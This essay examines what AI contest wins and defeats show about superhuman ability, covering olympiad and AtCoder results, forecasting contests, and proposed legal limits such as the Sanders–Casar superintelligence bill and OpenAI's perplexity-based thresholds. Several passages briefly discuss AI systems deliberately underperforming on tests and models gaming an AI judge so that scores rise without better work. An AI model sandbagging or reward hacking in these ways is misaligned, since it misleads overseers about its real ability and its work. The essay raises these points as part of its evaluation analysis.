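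Kapoor and colleagues say only that the chasm is growing, which could be true even if AI is improving at both kinds of task. But whether it is growing depends on the scale. Scores on many checkable benchmarks are near 100%, so the gap between them and scores on the freelance projects must have shrunk in percentage points. On a scale without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap may have widened. Nobody has yet measured both kinds of task on a single scale that would settle this.

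The olympiad is a second difficulty for the proposal, because written proofs have no automatic check. Human readers judge them by well-developed standards, and models met those standards in 2025. Epoch AI noted at the time that the lesson might extend to other kinds of work in which people recognise quality when they see it. The research proofs also count against the proposal. A computer can check a finished proof, but it cannot determine halfway through whether the approach will succeed. Agents that work on one problem for days must choose which approaches to pursue with little guidance, and doing that well looks very much like judgement. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, got interesting original research from Fable 5.2, although one enthusiastic user is much weaker evidence than a panel of reviewers.

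Models also fail on tasks that anyone could check, so difficulty of checking can't explain all their mistakes. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly at a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and across all four variants. Most of the errors came from misreading pictures.

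Even formal proofs need some human judgement. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports on an AI proof about the Yang–Mills equations, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but somebody still has to read those definitions to judge whether they capture the physical question.

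How much time and money each check takes seems to matter more than whether anyone can check the answer. Epoch's invention test is the clearest example. AI did worse than the simple version of the proposal implies, even though the result was fully measurable, since a training method either improves a model by a given amount or does not. Every measurement required an experiment on expensive hardware, and thousands of dollars bought far fewer trials than a programming system gets from its own test inputs. Judging a research direction takes even more time and money, because the experiment lasts months and occupies people throughout.

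On this view, developers could extend AI's reach by making work easier to check, most obviously by having AI models judge it, as NVIDIA's system did for its olympiad proofs. But that system's judges unanimously gave full marks to a proof with a wrong answer, and on Epoch's tasks, which have no answer key, models favoured their own work over better work by people. Training a model against such a judge would teach it to produce whatever the judge scores highly, and its scores would keep rising whether or not its work improved.

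## Whether a defeat shows that a system is below superhuman level

A defeat usually proves much less than a victory, although journalists often take a victory to show that the machine is superhuman and a defeat to show that people are ahead again. A system that loses a match may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and fail to show it under those conditions. The same doubt arises when a model falls short on Epoch AI's office tasks.

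### What a defeat leaves open

For a fixed program, a win and a loss are equally informative. Suppose a program beats the champion in either three games out of four or one out of four, and both rates seem equally likely beforehand. If it wins a game, the odds become 3 to 1 that it has the higher rate, and if it loses instead, they become 3 to 1 that it has the lower rate.

When the question is what AI can do, rather than how good one program is, a win is stronger evidence than a defeat. A modern entry combines a version of a model, a harness and a computing budget. If one such combination wins fairly, on new problems and without human help, AI can do at least that much, and later defeats of other entries don't change this. A defeat shows only that one combination failed on that day, and the developer may already have a better one.

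Anyone who had tested only the public models on the 2025 mathematical olympiad would have concluded that AI was far from a gold medal, but two unreleased models reached gold level on the same problems. The test also understated the public models' ability, since they later reached that level with the help of a harness.

Time limits can hide ability in the same way. OpenAI's system solved the two hardest problems in the 2026 AtCoder final after the first two hours, so they would have seemed beyond it if the contest had ended then. NVIDIA's system found its better solution to an olympiad problem only after the deadline.

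Defeats can also go out of date quickly. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 15 months after losing to him, Libratus beat four poker specialists 20 months after Claudico's defeat, and OpenAI went from second to first at AtCoder in a year. These examples were chosen with hindsight, though, and a system that loses does not always win later. Cicero's league games of 2022 are still the main evidence on negotiation in Diplomacy, and it is unclear whether this is because the best players are hard to beat or because few developers have tried.

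A system might also underperform on purpose, in which case its defeat would reveal little about its ability.

If people can explain away every defeat, though, nobody can test the claim that a system is superhuman. A defeat should count against claims about the particular system that lost. OpenAI chose its own model and harness for AtCoder in 2025, so its loss to Dębiak is fair evidence that the company had no system at the time that reliably beat the best programmers. A loss by a public model that an outsider ran with a basic harness would be much weaker evidence. A claim that no human can beat a program fails once somebody finds a repeatable way to win, as Pelrine did against KataGo.

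A win is weaker evidence of superhuman skill when the public hears only about wins. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of beating the best human score on a set of problems each time it runs, and its developer runs it privately 20 times. The chance that at least one run succeeds is 64%, and the developer could announce only that run.

### A first place and a tie in forecasting

In a forecasting contest, entrants give probabilities for questions such as whether a government will fall by a certain date, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). But in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson describes a separate Metaculus comparison on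 questions from May to August 2026, in which ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie.

Both results can be true, because the Cup ranked individual entrants and FutureEval compared teams. Combining forecasts cancels out errors that differ from one forecaster to the next, but not errors that they share. If each forecaster's typical error is *s*, and *r* is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, the typical error of the average of ten forecasts is

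team error = s × √(r + (1 − r)/10)

Suppose a professional's typical error is 10 percentage points and a bot's is 8. Suppose also that the correlation between errors is 0.2 among the professionals and 0.375 among the bots, because many bots run on the same few language models. The formula then gives both teams an error of 5.3 points. A single bot usually forecasts better than a single professional, but the bots make more of the same mistakes, so pooling helps them less. These numbers are invented, and neither result shows that this is what happened.

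The Cup result may also be partly due to luck. If its ten strongest people and ten strongest bots had been equally skilled, bots would still have taken both top places 24% of the time (10/20 × 9/19). The bots' human opponents also differed, since anyone can enter the Cup, while FutureEval used professionals.

The Cup is the more relevant result for whether AI is better than the best individual forecaster, though it is only one contest. FutureEval is a harder test because it compares bots with many experts working together, and the bots have not passed it. But the professionals' lead fell from 20 points in spring 2025 to close to zero by spring 2026, so the 2025 defeat was not a sign of a lasting human advantage. The gap may stay near zero, because some events are so hard to predict that even a much better forecaster could gain little.

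### Could a contest mark a legal line?

Several recent proposals would forbid AI above some level of ability, or make developers prove they have safeguards before going further. A proposal's definition of that level determines whether a contest could show that a system had reached it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories, almost 65,000 by the institute's later count, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The call does not define superintelligence, but an accompanying paragraph describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

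Winning a contest could not show that a system had reached superhuman level, because a contest covers one kind of task and the description of that level covers nearly all of them. Defeats are more useful evidence. The word "essentially" in the description allows for a few exceptions, so a single loss would not be enough to rule a system out, but a system that people kept beating in many different fields would not meet the description. Even then, the result would apply only to the versions tested.

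Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, uses a different test in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is most concerned about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and he proposes a limit enforced mainly through caps on computing power. A contest win is evidence of intelligence at one task. KataGo, which plays only one game, falls well short of the limit, while a general model that wins several unrelated contests, working alone for hours, comes closer. Contest results alone could not show that a system had crossed the limit, since an agent also needs to choose and pursue goals in settings without fixed rules.

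### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the plan, defines a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of fields, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to disempower humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but its wording is the most detailed attempt so far to set a legal threshold for superintelligence.

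Contests could provide evidence under the performance definition, but the summary does not specify which humans count. If the reference is an average adult, the systems of 2026 have already exceeded human performance in mathematics, programming and several other fields. Someone could argue that these fields make up a broad range, and someone else could reply that they all involve short problems with clear answers. If the reference is the best human, there is less evidence of superhuman performance.

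It also matters whether a definition requires a system to match top humans or exceed them, because a perfect paper at the mathematical olympiad matches the best students but can't show that a system exceeds them. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Under that wording, a tie would not count, and a few contest wins would fall well short of "most".

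Sanders and Casar also include systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. This addresses much of the asymmetry between wins and losses, because a developer could not rely on a poor score from a model that would do far better in a different harness, as GLM 5.2 did on the 2026 mathematical olympiad problems.

No organiser could stage a contest in disempowering humanity. At most, contests could test some of the skills involved, such as hacking or persuasion.

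The bill also sets a lower threshold, banning any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. The first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. A contest win is a good way to prove a capacity because one clear success is enough. TasteVal, which compares models with experts at choosing AI experiments, comes closest to a contest in this skill, though evidence from inside AI companies would be more direct.

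In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the bill's sponsors say in their own press release that current models can automate research and hack into computers. By that account, AI companies have already crossed the bill's line. The criticism is fair because the bill does not specify how much research a system must automate before the ban applies. However, a press release would not decide a court case, and OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

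The bill uses a computing threshold for its temporary pause on advanced AI. According to Stan's description of the sponsors' section-by-section summary, the pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. A regulator can check this figure from a developer's records before the system enters any contest. But computing is a rough guide to ability, since Deep Fritz beat a world chess champion on much weaker hardware than Deep Blue's.

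### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's objections

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed their own limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold. Downes considers this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, since a safeguard requirement could delay a developer for a long time, but he is right that evolving limits may end up rising as the models improve.

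The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it a week earlier as a shared metric for the whole industry, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. The model reads a text it has never seen and gives a probability to each possible next word fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and

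perplexity = e^loss

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code. That is a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

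Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with three main objections:

1. Each company measures loss on its own code, so one company's figure is not comparable with another's.
2. Loss misses what a model learns after its initial training on text. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.
3. If companies agree to limit only the initial training, they will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

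An outside body could partly answer the first objection by testing every model on the same secret text. It would have to calculate the loss per character, because companies split text into fragments differently. The second objection is harder to answer, because reinforcement learning and better harnesses have produced large gains that need not change the loss. Kaplan works for a competitor, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's index either, but his argument does not depend on the index's exact scores.

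A contest result could not show that a system had crossed a limit set by perplexity. A model might win at AtCoder with its loss still above the limit, or be beaten with its loss below it. A perplexity limit also fits Altman and Brockman's first principle badly, because they want to limit AI "relative to people" and a loss of 0.76 doesn't compare a system with people, as a contest does.

### The case for and against contests

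Contests avoid several of the difficulties Kaplan identifies. Every company faces the same new problems, outsiders can see the results, and the scores reflect the whole system, including its later training and its harness. The humans used for comparison are known people who entered under known rules, which is a much clearer reference than the bill's undefined "human cognitive performance".

Contests cover few skills, and these are not necessarily the dangerous ones. A rule that applied to any system better than the best human at a recognised contest would have covered the chess computer Deep Blue, but would miss a system that was excellent at manipulating people and mediocre at olympiad geometry.

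Entry is also voluntary, and companies choose which model to enter. They now compete for the publicity of winning. But the bill would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, and a developer that won enough contests would be supplying evidence against itself. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to enter a weaker model or none.

The evidence would also arrive late. Most major contests take place once a year, and a system must exist before it can win one. The bill bans development and possession as well as release, so the developer would have broken the law before the victory, perhaps months earlier. A computing threshold applies before training is finished, which is its main advantage over a contest.

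If lawmakers use contests at all, a win could oblige a developer to give outside evaluators access to the system, but a loss should not count as permission to continue. Kaplan's post also raises the idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could test unreleased models and choose the harness and computing budget, so a developer could no longer avoid a test by not entering a contest. They would still have to find strong human competitors for each skill they measured and watch for systems that deliberately underperformed.
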